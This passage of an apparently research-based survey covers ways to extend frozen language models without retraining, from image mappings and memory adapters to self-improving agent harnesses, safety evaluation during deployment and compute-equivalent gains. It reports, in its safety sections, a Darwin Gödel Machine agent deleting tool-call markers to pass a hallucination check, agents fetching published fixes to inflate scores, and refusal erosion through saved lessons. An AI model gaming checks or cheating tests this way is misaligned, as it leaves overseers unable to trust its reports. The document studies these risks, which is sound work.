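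With BEIT's embeddings, the text model's overall score on questions was lower than with no image. The embeddings still carried some information, because when the text model named the wrong animal, its answer was about as close to the right one as its wrong answers with CLIP's embeddings were. Merullo and colleagues then tried a version of BEIT that had also been trained to classify images. With the same frozen text model, its caption score was 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. The poor captions had therefore come from the original encoder, which had not learned to distinguish the categories that words distinguish.

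Merullo and colleagues conclude that text models and image models arrange concepts similarly enough for a linear layer to translate between them. The layer is a fixed table of multipliers, so it could hardly have given GPT-J a concept of a squirrel if the model did not already have something like one, linked to the right words. They also trained a comparison system, MAGMA, that adjusted the encoder and added adapters to the text model. It scored 38.7 on captions and 41.5 per cent on questions, so the extra training brought no consistent benefit.

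The results support a shared structure for common objects and their visible properties, but not a close match overall. GPT-J's internal representations correlated very little with those of the encoders on a standard measure of similarity, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The text model can also guess details from what often occurs together in text, so it may add a sandcastle after recognising a beach.

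### Soft prompts

A soft prompt uses the same entry point without any outside data. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed a few extra embeddings before a frozen model's input and trained them by the same backward calculation. These embeddings do not have to match any word in the vocabulary, and they stay the same for every input in a task. For the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, a prompt of five embeddings has 20,480 trained numbers.

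With prompts of 100 embeddings, the largest T5 matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but smaller models did not. Before freezing the models, the researchers had trained them further to continue ordinary text, though the largest one gained little from this.

Frozen's blacked-out version was in effect a soft prompt, because its encoder received the same black image every time. The 5-point gap on VQAv2 therefore measures what the images added beyond a good soft prompt.

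### Joining two frozen models

Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, connected two language models with a method called CALM. A small model and a large one process the same text, and both stay frozen. At regular intervals between layers, a trained linear layer converts the small model's hidden states to the large model's size. A trained attention layer then picks out what is relevant and adds it to the large model's hidden states:

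new state = large model's state + attention(large model's state, converted small-model states)

In the clearest test, the small model had memorised 25,000 made-up codes, each standing for a number, but it could not do arithmetic. The large model could do arithmetic but had never seen the codes. The training data for the connections covered only a fifth of the codes, yet the joined system could handle the rest. Accuracy is in per cent:

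| Task | Small model | Large model | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace codes with their numbers | 98.1 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| Arithmetic on numbers | 4.2 | 73.7 | 72.0 |
| Arithmetic on codes | 0.7 | 0.0 | 84.3 |

Practical tasks brought smaller gains. Bansal and colleagues connected a large model to a small one trained on many less common languages, and the pair translated into English better than the large model alone for 175 of 192 languages. On HumanEval, a test of completing short programs, connecting a small model trained on code raised the large model's score from 16.4 to 22.5 per cent. However, connecting a small model with random weights raised it to 20.1, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the small model's training. That training mattered much more in translation, where a model with random weights improved results for only 43 languages.

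### Memories inside the hidden states

Other systems use this route to add stored facts. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) attaches a memory to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. The memory has 11 small adapters by Wind's count. Together they have about 265 million parameters and take up 530 megabytes, or 7 per cent of the base model's size. Most are classifiers that read the model's embeddings or hidden states. If a user writes that her husband Mark is a doctor, they pick out the person, the relation and the value, and a program stores the fact. When she later asks what Mark does, other adapters work out which relation she means and the program looks up the answer.

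The system inserts the answer into the model's attention at layer 35 of 36, at the first word of the reply. It uses a scaled-up copy of the answer's row in the model's output matrix. This matrix has one row of numbers for each token, and a hidden state that points along the row for "doctor" gives that word a high score. Wind had first trained a network to produce the inserted numbers, but the network only memorised its 68 training facts and failed on all eight new ones. The matrix rows, which need no training, worked for seven of the eight.

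On 132 test cases, the system retrieved the right answer in 94.4 per cent of the easy ones, 45.2 per cent of the medium ones and 19.4 per cent of the hard ones, or 57.6 per cent overall. It failed all 16 cases in which a sentence had more than one subject or object. Identifying the relation was the weakest step, with 47.3 per cent accuracy, and caused 64 of the 72 extraction errors. The system can insert only one token at a time, so it cannot give an answer such as "New York". Wind did not compare it with pasting the facts into the prompt. The experiment shows that stored facts can enter a frozen model through its hidden states, but gives no reason to prefer this to text retrieval.

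*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) adds a memory to Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model's encoder turns the input into hidden states, and its decoder reads them while writing a reply. The model normally discards these states afterwards. Jeong's system adds them to a memory bank of fixed size, where older content fades by 5 per cent at each turn of the conversation, and a trained adapter makes the bank readable to the decoder. Jeong tested six designs with 1.0 to 21.0 million added parameters. After training, the adapter's weights stay fixed too, but the bank keeps changing, so the system can continue to take in information without further training compute.

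Jeong measured what share of the possible improvement in answers the memory delivered on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. With a small bank, three designs stayed close to zero and the other three averaged between 9 and 12 per cent. With a bank ten times larger, all six averaged between 8 and 12 per cent. The larger bank raised the scores of the three weakest designs, but the best small-bank design fell from 11.9 to 10.7 per cent. These figures may be too high, because the measure counts a worse answer as zero rather than negative, so random changes to the answers would produce a positive score. Jeong calls the work a pilot study, with one training run per design on one dataset.

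### Whether the ability was already there

An image mapping lets a text model do something it could not do before, but much of what the model uses was already in its weights. This matters for safety, according to Donoway, Joren and colleagues' *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), because people with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with little data and computation, while the barrier is higher and easier to predict if the model has to learn the capability from nothing. Test scores cannot distinguish the two cases, because in either one a model can start at zero and improve with training.

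For each training example, their proposed measure takes the model's error just before learning from that example and subtracts the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length, in bits. Suppose two models start with an error 2 bits above their final level. One reaches that level after 10 examples, so it absorbs at most 20 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 1 bit, so it absorbs 1,000 bits. The two models could have identical scores before and after training, but the first pattern suggests a latent ability. Donoway and colleagues designed the measure for fine-tuning, but it needs only recorded errors, so it could also work for mappings.

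Soft prompts offer a simpler test because they bring in no outside data. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which training task applies. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every degree of bias. A soft prompt of six embeddings was enough for near-perfect predictions about a coin with a bias of 0.2. No soft prompt worked as well when the bias could be either 0.2 or 0.8, though changing the weights could solve this task. More evidence narrows such a network's predictions to a single bias, so a prompt cannot make it predict as if exactly two biases were possible.

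According to *Skill Neologisms* (2026), training a soft prompt can succeed only if the frozen weights already contain the circuits that the task needs (circuits are the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation). This fits the coin experiment, but Genewein and colleagues also found that soft prompts made networks with random weights predict coin flips well, even though those networks had no learned skills to bring out. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer exists that can approximate any function in a very broad class, given the right prompt. It also proves that, for a given single-layer model, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise. What a soft prompt can add therefore depends on the model and is not always limited to skills learned in training.

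For image mappings, the evidence suggests that the text model supplied words, facts and the ability to answer questions, while the encoder supplied the ability to tell a squirrel from a rabbit. In the code experiment, neither model could do arithmetic on codes, but each had half of the skill. The combined ability was new, and adding it took little training because the parts that need the most training already existed. Someone who tests a text model by itself will find that it can't use images, but won't learn from this that one linear layer could be enough to add that ability.

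### Size, cost and access

For the 70-billion-parameter example model, whose embeddings have 8,192 numbers, a linear mapping from an image encoder with 1,024 numbers would need:

1,024 × 8,192 = 8.4 million parameters

That is 0.012 per cent of the model's size. Suppose training uses three million captioned images, each taking up 120 positions in the input, for a total of 3.6 × 10^8 tokens. At 4 FLOP per parameter per token, the rate for training through frozen weights, this takes:

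4 × (7 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^8) = 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about one sixty-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model, and a single A100 chip at typical utilisation could do it in one or two weeks. The estimate leaves out the image encoder, which a builder can usually download ready-made. Merullo and colleagues used 16 A100s for about 1.75 days per model. Their text model was much smaller, but they made about ten passes through the images.

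The mapping would fit in a 17-megabyte file. Merullo and colleagues published their linear layers, so anyone who downloads GPT-J and the matching encoder can add image input without training anything. A mapping works only with the model it was trained for, but this offers little protection once that model's weights are public.

Adding a new mapping, like adding the audio connector, requires either access to the weights or a provider willing to run the training. Bansal and colleagues assume they can read both models' weights and hidden states and run the backward calculation. Jeong notes that adding attention layers to the decoder requires source-level access to an open-weight model. A provider asked to run the training would know about the addition and could refuse it. Rules that keep a model's weights on the developer's servers therefore restrict who can add a mapping, but not who can add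 text retrieval.

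## Agent programs that store what they learn outside the model

Builders supplied the contents of most of the memories and mappings described so far. An agent harness, the program around a model, can also fill a store itself by saving notes on what worked. The system can then improve with use without anyone retraining the model.

### One task in two runs

In each round of the loop, the model outputs an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. When the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit, the harness prompts a model, often the same one, for lessons that would help next time and saves them in a file.

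Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that prints the wrong due date on invoices. The agent's first test command fails because the tests need the billing settings file, which the agent finds after three more actions. The agent then corrects the date in the code that prints invoices, but the tests still fail because a calendar module recalculates the date. After 14 actions the tests pass. The harness saves two lines: "Run the tests with the billing settings" and "Change due dates in the calendar module."

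A week later, a colleague's update overwrites the fix, and the company gives the agent the same task again. This time the harness puts the two saved lines into the prompt. The agent runs the right test command at once, edits the calendar module and finishes in four actions.

The two runs use the same weights and differ only by about 40 tokens of input. For the 70-billion-parameter example model, reading 40 tokens takes 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP, around one trillionth of its training compute. The lines help only because they are true, and if the agent had drawn the wrong lesson, the second run would have started from a mistake.

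### A playbook of written lessons

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a method for keeping such notes. The notes form a playbook of short items, each containing one strategy, fact or common mistake and a count of how often it helped or misled. The model attempts a task and marks which items were useful. In a separate call, the same model reviews the attempt and draws lessons from it, and in another it turns them into new or revised items. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. The playbook is plain text, and the method involves no training.

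Adding items one at a time avoids a problem with an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrote all its notes after each task. In one test, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next rewrite, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved with no notes.

The main test was AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email. The agent used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The table gives the average of four completion scores, in per cent. Only some versions had access to the correct answers while building the playbook.

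| Method | Correct answers available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No playbook | no | 42.4 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | yes | 46.0 |
| ACE without the review step or repeated passes | yes | 55.1 |
| ACE without repeated passes | yes | 56.8 |
| ACE | yes | 59.4 |
| ACE | no | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning during the test | no | 51.9 |
| ACE, learning during the test | no | 56.1 |
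| ACE, learning during the test after earlier practice | no | 59.5 |

The simplest version of ACE provides about three-quarters of the gain, and the separate review and repeated passes over the practice tasks add the rest. The versions that learned during the test attempted each task before saving anything from it, so they could not simply copy an answer.

ACE worked on AppWorld without being given correct answers because the agent could see whether its code ran. The agent gets no such signal on FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial documents with one of 139 categories. With correct answers, the playbook raised accuracy on FiNER from 70.7 to 78.3 per cent. When the agent learned during the test without them, accuracy fell to 67.3 per cent. A system that writes its own lessons can therefore get worse with experience if it cannot tell success from failure. However, ACE still improved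 results on a set of financial calculations without correct answers.

Building the AppWorld playbook took 357 attempts and a little over two and a half hours.

### A bank of past cases

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores whole cases instead of lessons. Each case contains a task, the system's plan for it and whether the plan worked. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes the plan, and another OpenAI model carries out each part with tools such as web search. Before planning, the program retrieves a few past cases, including failures, and adds them to GPT-4.1's prompt.

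The simpler version of the system picks the cases most similar to the new task, much like text retrieval. The other version trains a small two-layer network to estimate Q, the probability that a given case will lead to success on the current task. After each task the network's error is:

error = −r × log Q − (1 − r) × log(1 − Q)

Here r is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the network gave a case a Q of 0.8, the error is 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure. A failure therefore changes the network much more, and cases that look relevant but mislead the planner gradually get lower scores. Zhou and colleagues trained only this network. The cases are text, and both language models stayed fixed.

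They measured what each part of the harness adds on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, and on seven question sets that include HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The figures are percentages, as judged by another model:

| Configuration | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Seven question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | 21.5 | 8.7 | 62.8 |
| With tools | 84.8 | 15.8 | 60.7 |
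| With tools and a planner | 89.7 | 17.4 | 72.2 |
| With tools, a planner and stored cases | 95.0 | 24.4 | 80.4 |

Stored cases added between 5 and 8 points, and the prompt did not need many of them. In a separate comparison on the seven sets, one case raised the score from 72.2 to 77.9 per cent, four cases raised it to 78.5, and 32 cases scored slightly lower than four.

Zhou and colleagues also cite rising scores over five rounds as evidence that the system keeps learning, but most of the rise must have a cause other than the stored cases, perhaps repeated attempts at the same questions. The score with the trained network rose from 80.5 to 85.4 per cent, while the score without stored cases rose slightly more, from 78.7 to 84.5 per cent, so the advantage from the cases shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0. A different experiment gives better evidence of learning, because cases collected on four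 of the question sets improved results on the other three by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

The system's best-known result is 87.9 per cent on the validation questions of GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools. This score should also be read with caution, because it allows three attempts per question and the memory had collected cases from those same questions. With that memory, the system scored 79.4 per cent on GAIA's separate test questions, which is a fairer measure.

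### A harness that rewrites itself

ACE and Memento change what the harness puts into the prompt, but not the harness's code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite that code as well. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested each change instead.

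The starting agent used a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its two tools were a command line and an editor that could only replace whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. OpenAI's o1 read the log of a task the agent had failed and proposed one improvement, which the agent programmed into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more and was added to the archive, even if it scored badly.

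The chance of picking an agent was proportional to:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working versions already made from it)

An agent with a score of 0.5 and four working descendants has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent with a score of 0.4 and no descendants has a weight of 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the lower-scoring agent. This weighting kept the search from staying with one early success. Two ancestors of the best final agent scored lower than the versions they came from.

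SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. Scores are in per cent:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

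When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where improved agents make the later changes, therefore accounts for about 11 of the 30 points. The table reports Polyglot scores on the same 50 tasks that the search used to choose agents, so some of that gain comes from selection. On the full set of Polyglot tasks, the best agent scored 30.7 per cent.

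The new code lets the agent view selected lines and replace exact passages of a file. It also makes several attempts at a task and asks a model to choose the best, which takes more inference compute. One SWE-bench run lasted about two weeks and cost about $22,000, but the researchers trained no model. Of the three designs, only Memento involves training, and the network it trains is far too small to matter for a compute threshold.

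### Moving a harness to another model

The researchers tested whether a harness developed with one model helps another by swapping the model inside the best agents. Scores are again in per cent:

| Harness developed on | New model | With starting harness | With evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
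| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The SWE-bench harness transferred well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from it than the model it was developed with, probably because the crude starting tools had limited the newer model. The Polyglot harness raised each Claude model's score by little more than one point. Gains this small are weak evidence of general improvement, though Jenny Zhang and colleagues count them as such evidence along with the SWE-bench results. Both Claude models scored more than twice as high as o3-mini with the starting harness, so the changes may mainly have corrected o3-mini's weaknesses.

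A model that reasons more can also do worse in a given harness. When Zhou and colleagues replaced Memento's planner, GPT-4.1, with the reasoning model o3, the single-attempt score on GAIA fell from 70.9 to 63.0 per cent. The new planner often answered without making a plan, or wrote one so long that it misled the model carrying it out.

Qizheng Zhang and colleagues report that ACE's written playbooks also improved results with GPT-5.1 and two open-weight models. This shows that the method works with different models, but not that one model can use a playbook written by another. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) tests such transfer with a system that also improves the procedure for writing the playbook. Moving the system's playbooks from a strong model to a weak one reduced performance, but by 4 to 7 per cent less than with other methods. The system also needed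 4.8 times fewer practice attempts than ACE.

Several successors extend the Darwin Gödel Machine. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents makes both the agent and the procedure for changing it editable, with gains in more than one field.

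It is still unclear how much an evolved harness would add to the strongest models of late 2026. Jenny Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models need simpler harnesses on existing coding tests. They expect external memory, advanced tools and parallel work to remain useful on harder tasks, because a model cannot absorb these into its weights.

### Tests before release

A safety test examines a system at one moment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights kept changing in use. In its example, a coding assistant refuses some requests, and users object that they are security professionals. Many are telling the truth, so the assistant learns to refuse less often. After six months, the test report no longer describes the model in use. The essay limits this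 argument to weight changes and explicitly excludes memory and retrieval, because someone can delete a harmful document.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues extend the argument to systems with fixed weights. They treat a system's behaviour as dependent on its current state, which includes saved notes as well as weights. For instance, a harness could save the lesson that users who call themselves security professionals are usually genuine. The agent might then refuse less often in every later session, like the assistant in the essay. They call this kind of erosion plausible for systems with stored memories, but their evidence comes mostly from long conversations and fine-tuning, where it has already happened.

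Stored memories also multiply the systems to test, because a thousand customers who each build up their own notes end up with a thousand different systems that share one weight file. Developers cannot feasibly test every system after every new lesson. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running systems through long sequences of simulated experience before release, to see how they can change, and forecasting further changes during use. Monitoring alone is not enough, because developers calibrate their monitors on the version they release, before it starts learning from customers.

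Their classification groups changes to an agent's architecture with changes to weights. By that standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine belongs with retrained models, even though its weights never changed. This makes sense for testing, because testing the starting agent would have revealed little about the later one, which solved two and a half times as many SWE-bench tasks.

Developers can try out their own harnesses before release, but they cannot foresee everything customers will build. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a harness costs little compared with training a model, and that anyone can copy a known design. One of their examples is a complex harness that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025.

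Outsiders have trouble telling which system a developer tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of 13 model developers and hosting companies. None of them published enough to trace a safety evaluation to the system customers use.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that goals and values could spread between copies of a model through a shared memory bank. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* adds that harmful goals which arise this way might never appear in tests before release. As an example of an odd trait spreading during use, it cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. That episode shows that a trait can spread in public, but it doesn't show that a harmful goal has spread through an agent's private notes.

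### Reading and deleting what a system has learned

The main reply to these concerns is that people can read saved text and delete the parts they object to. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights, which the Oxford Martin essay compares to brain surgery. A developer can restore an older weight file, but this also discards everything useful the model has learned since. With a playbook, someone can delete a single item and keep the rest. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues suggest doing this to comply with privacy law or to remove advice that an expert finds wrong.

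In a side experiment, researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its model from pretending to have used tools. The harness added a marker to the log at each real tool call, and a hidden check looked for copies of those markers in the model's text. One agent got a perfect score after two changes because it had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to find. The researchers could identify the exact lines of code responsible, which would have been much harder if the change had been in the weights. But someone had to look beyond the score to find the problem, since the score looked like complete success.

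A provider with many customers would find it difficult to read everything, because each customer would have a different playbook, and those in *Meta Context Engineering* run to as many as 86,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. Automation can help. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scanner that checks lessons before a company's agents save them, and blocks, rewrites or adds a warning to risky ones. In 168 trials, it wrongly blocked only one lesson. These trials used synthetic cases with planted faults, which are probably easier to judge than lessons an attacker has disguised.

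Even a lesson that looks sensible can do harm, so the system in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests each lesson before keeping it. The tests include tasks the agent has already solved, since a new lesson may cause it to fail at them. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers agents that control robots, recommends that the mechanism proposing a change should not be the only one used to evaluate it. It also recommends keeping earlier versions so that operators can reverse a change, although this cannot undo physical harm a robot has already caused.

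Deleting a lesson may not remove all of its effects. If an operator deletes one of Memento's cases, the small network has still learned from it. An agent may also have written other lessons that build on the deleted one. Servers keep processed copies of prompts to save computation, and these may still contain the lesson. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes early research on erasing the influence of text from such copies.

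Deletion also requires access to the store. A provider can search the memories it hosts for customers and remove an item, but it cannot do this with a playbook that a customer keeps on its own machines.

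## The attempt to price additions in units of training compute

The experiments described so far measured gains in perplexity, test accuracy or tasks completed, which cannot be compared directly with a legal threshold set in FLOP. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a model as much as an addition does.

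### From a test score to a multiplier

Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score with the addition in place. Then estimate C′, the compute that a similar model would need to reach the same score without the addition:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Ideally, both models are compute-optimal, meaning that no other balance of model size and training data would have reached the same score with less compute.

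Estimating C′ requires a scaling curve, which shows how scores rise with training compute. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter example model scores 50 per cent on a test, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points (both figures are invented):

score = 50 + 10 × log10(C / (6.3 × 10^24))

A document search raises the model's score to 57 per cent. On this curve, a model without the search would need 10^(7/10), or 5.0, times as much compute to score 7 points higher. The gain is therefore 5, and on this test the example model with its search matches a plain model trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10^25, although the example model itself is below it. A gain of 1.6, or 2 points on this test, would have been enough to reach the threshold. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take a gain of 16, or 12 points.

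Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other papers. In one of these, a second model rated candidate answers to mathematics problems, and training it on human ratings of each reasoning step raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times as much training compute had scored 20 points higher, so they estimated the gain as equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. Where they had too few scores to draw a curve, they looked for a small model with the addition that beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute.

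### Five types of addition and what they cost

Davidson and colleagues sort additions into five types, only some of which leave the weights unchanged. Prompting changes the input text and scaffolding puts a harness around the model, so neither changes any weights. Choosing among several answers can also leave the main model unchanged, though it often involves training another model to rate them. In the tool experiments the paper surveys, researchers fine-tuned the model to use the tools. The fifth type, better data, always changes the weights because it works through fine-tuning.

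| Addition | Main model's weights | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Inference cost, multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | unchanged | over 26 on one set of tests, about 2 on others | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | unchanged | over 9 on many tests | 0 | 10 |
| LATS, a harness that searches through possible actions | unchanged | over 10 on programming | 0 | 80 |
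| Choosing the best of 100 answers | unchanged, but a fine-tuned copy rates the answers | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Toolformer | fine-tuned | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | fine-tuned | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Most of the estimated gains were equivalent to more than 5 times as much training compute, and many to more than 20 times. Heim and Koessler cite the study but understate the effect, describing it as up to 5 to 20 times. The highest estimates involve fine-tuning, including one of over 3,900 times for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Still, three of the additions in the table involve no training, and their best results are equivalent to roughly ten times as much training compute or more.

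These three use their extra compute at inference. To solve a programming problem, LATS tries five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice for each option, for a total of up to 80 calls. If the example model writes 1,000 tokens per call, the 79 extra calls take 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP. Training the model with ten times the compute would take another 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as the harness would add over five billion problems. A company with millions of customers might prefer to train a better model, but someone who needs a dangerous capability only a few times would use far less compute with the harness.

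### Where the conversion breaks down

The result depends heavily on how steep the scaling curve is. In the invented example, a 7-point improvement was equivalent to 5 times as much training compute. If a tenfold increase in compute added 5 points, the same improvement would be equivalent to 25 times as much, and if it added 2 points, about 3,200 times. A huge gain can therefore mean that extra training barely helps on that test, rather than that the addition is very good. The method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test for fine-tuning on scientific papers combined with a majority vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of their own figures implausible.

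Sparse data make this worse. The estimate for LATS on HotpotQA uses only two models, whose scores differed by 15 points and whose training compute differed by an estimated factor of ten. LATS beat a simpler harness by 39 points, so the formula equates it to a 10^(39/15)-fold increase in training compute, or about 400-fold. A line can be drawn through any two points, so these scores can't test the formula's assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

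The estimate for step-by-step reasoning shrank when Davidson and colleagues repeated it with better data. The gain of over 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size, so scaling up looked less effective than it should have. With another family of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, yet the estimated gain was 0.05, which would suggest serious harm. The estimate was misleading because the larger model had scored below the smaller one, so the curve showed scores falling with scale.

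The conversion does not work for tasks that a bare model cannot attempt. A model without tools cannot operate laboratory equipment, however long it is trained, so there is no C′ to estimate. This excludes many of the additions that matter most for safety. A gain also applies only to the test used to measure it, whereas extra training tends to improve many abilities at once. Researchers also have an incentive to report the tests on which their method did best.

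It is also unclear whether the gains from separate additions multiply when they are combined. On a straight scaling curve, multiplying two gains is the same as adding their points. If a search and a harness each add 7 points, for a gain of 5 each, their combined gain is 25 only if they add 14 points together. If they add only 10 points because they partly fix the same mistakes, the combined gain is 10. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish in this way, but few of the papers they surveyed tested additions both separately and together. In one that came close, six techniques were added one after another to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, but three of the six slightly lowered the score when they were added.

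### Measured effects of the harness

In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built agents on several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and gave them 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering research questions. With a simple harness, GPT-4 before OpenAI's fine-tuning completed 5 per cent of the tasks, and the June 2023 version completed 30 per cent. METR then added better tools to the harness, along with a fine-tuned copy of the model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

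OpenAI's fine-tuning improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best harness. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable through such additions once a competent developer has trained it to act as an agent. However, METR tried only a few techniques, and it probably overestimated the effect of the fine-tuning because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4.

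Newer measurements seem to disagree. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. On another leaderboard, a single model's score varied by up to nearly 48 points. But Liu and Han (2026) note in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that almost all such comparisons rest on one run per harness. In an earlier study they cite, ten identical runs of one system differed by up to 6 points. Some harnesses also score badly only because nobody has connected them properly to the test. In another study Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

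Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks in the median case, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in every run, whichever harness it used. But with one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not continue responses that had been cut off at the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led one of the other harnesses by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

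The researchers also had to discard their early runs, in which the agents had web access. Agents using the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71 per cent of attempts. A tool can therefore greatly raise a score without making the system better at programming.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) similarly found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's harness Codex gave models a significantly longer time horizon than METR's simpler harnesses did. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex in 14.5 per cent with GPT-5. Both products are designed for work with a human who checks in often, so the test may miss some of their value. The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark),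 METR* attributes much of the practical progress of 2025 to these two products and criticises METR for not testing them, though METR had already tried both in earlier checks.

These studies compare one working harness with another, and even the plainest harness in Liu and Han's study let the model run any command on the computer. Davidson and colleagues mostly compared models with and without an addition. This difference explains much of the disagreement. Giving a model tools for the first time can bring a very large gain, as it did for Memento on short factual questions, but replacing one good set of tools with another usually brings little.

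Cost varies more than accuracy between harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses tested. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that records both accuracy and cost, and found that changing the harness could in some cases cut the cost of the same accuracy about 100-fold. They estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a change equals about two years of progress. This is another way to measure an addition's effect, but it is based on the cost of running a model and cannot be converted into training compute.

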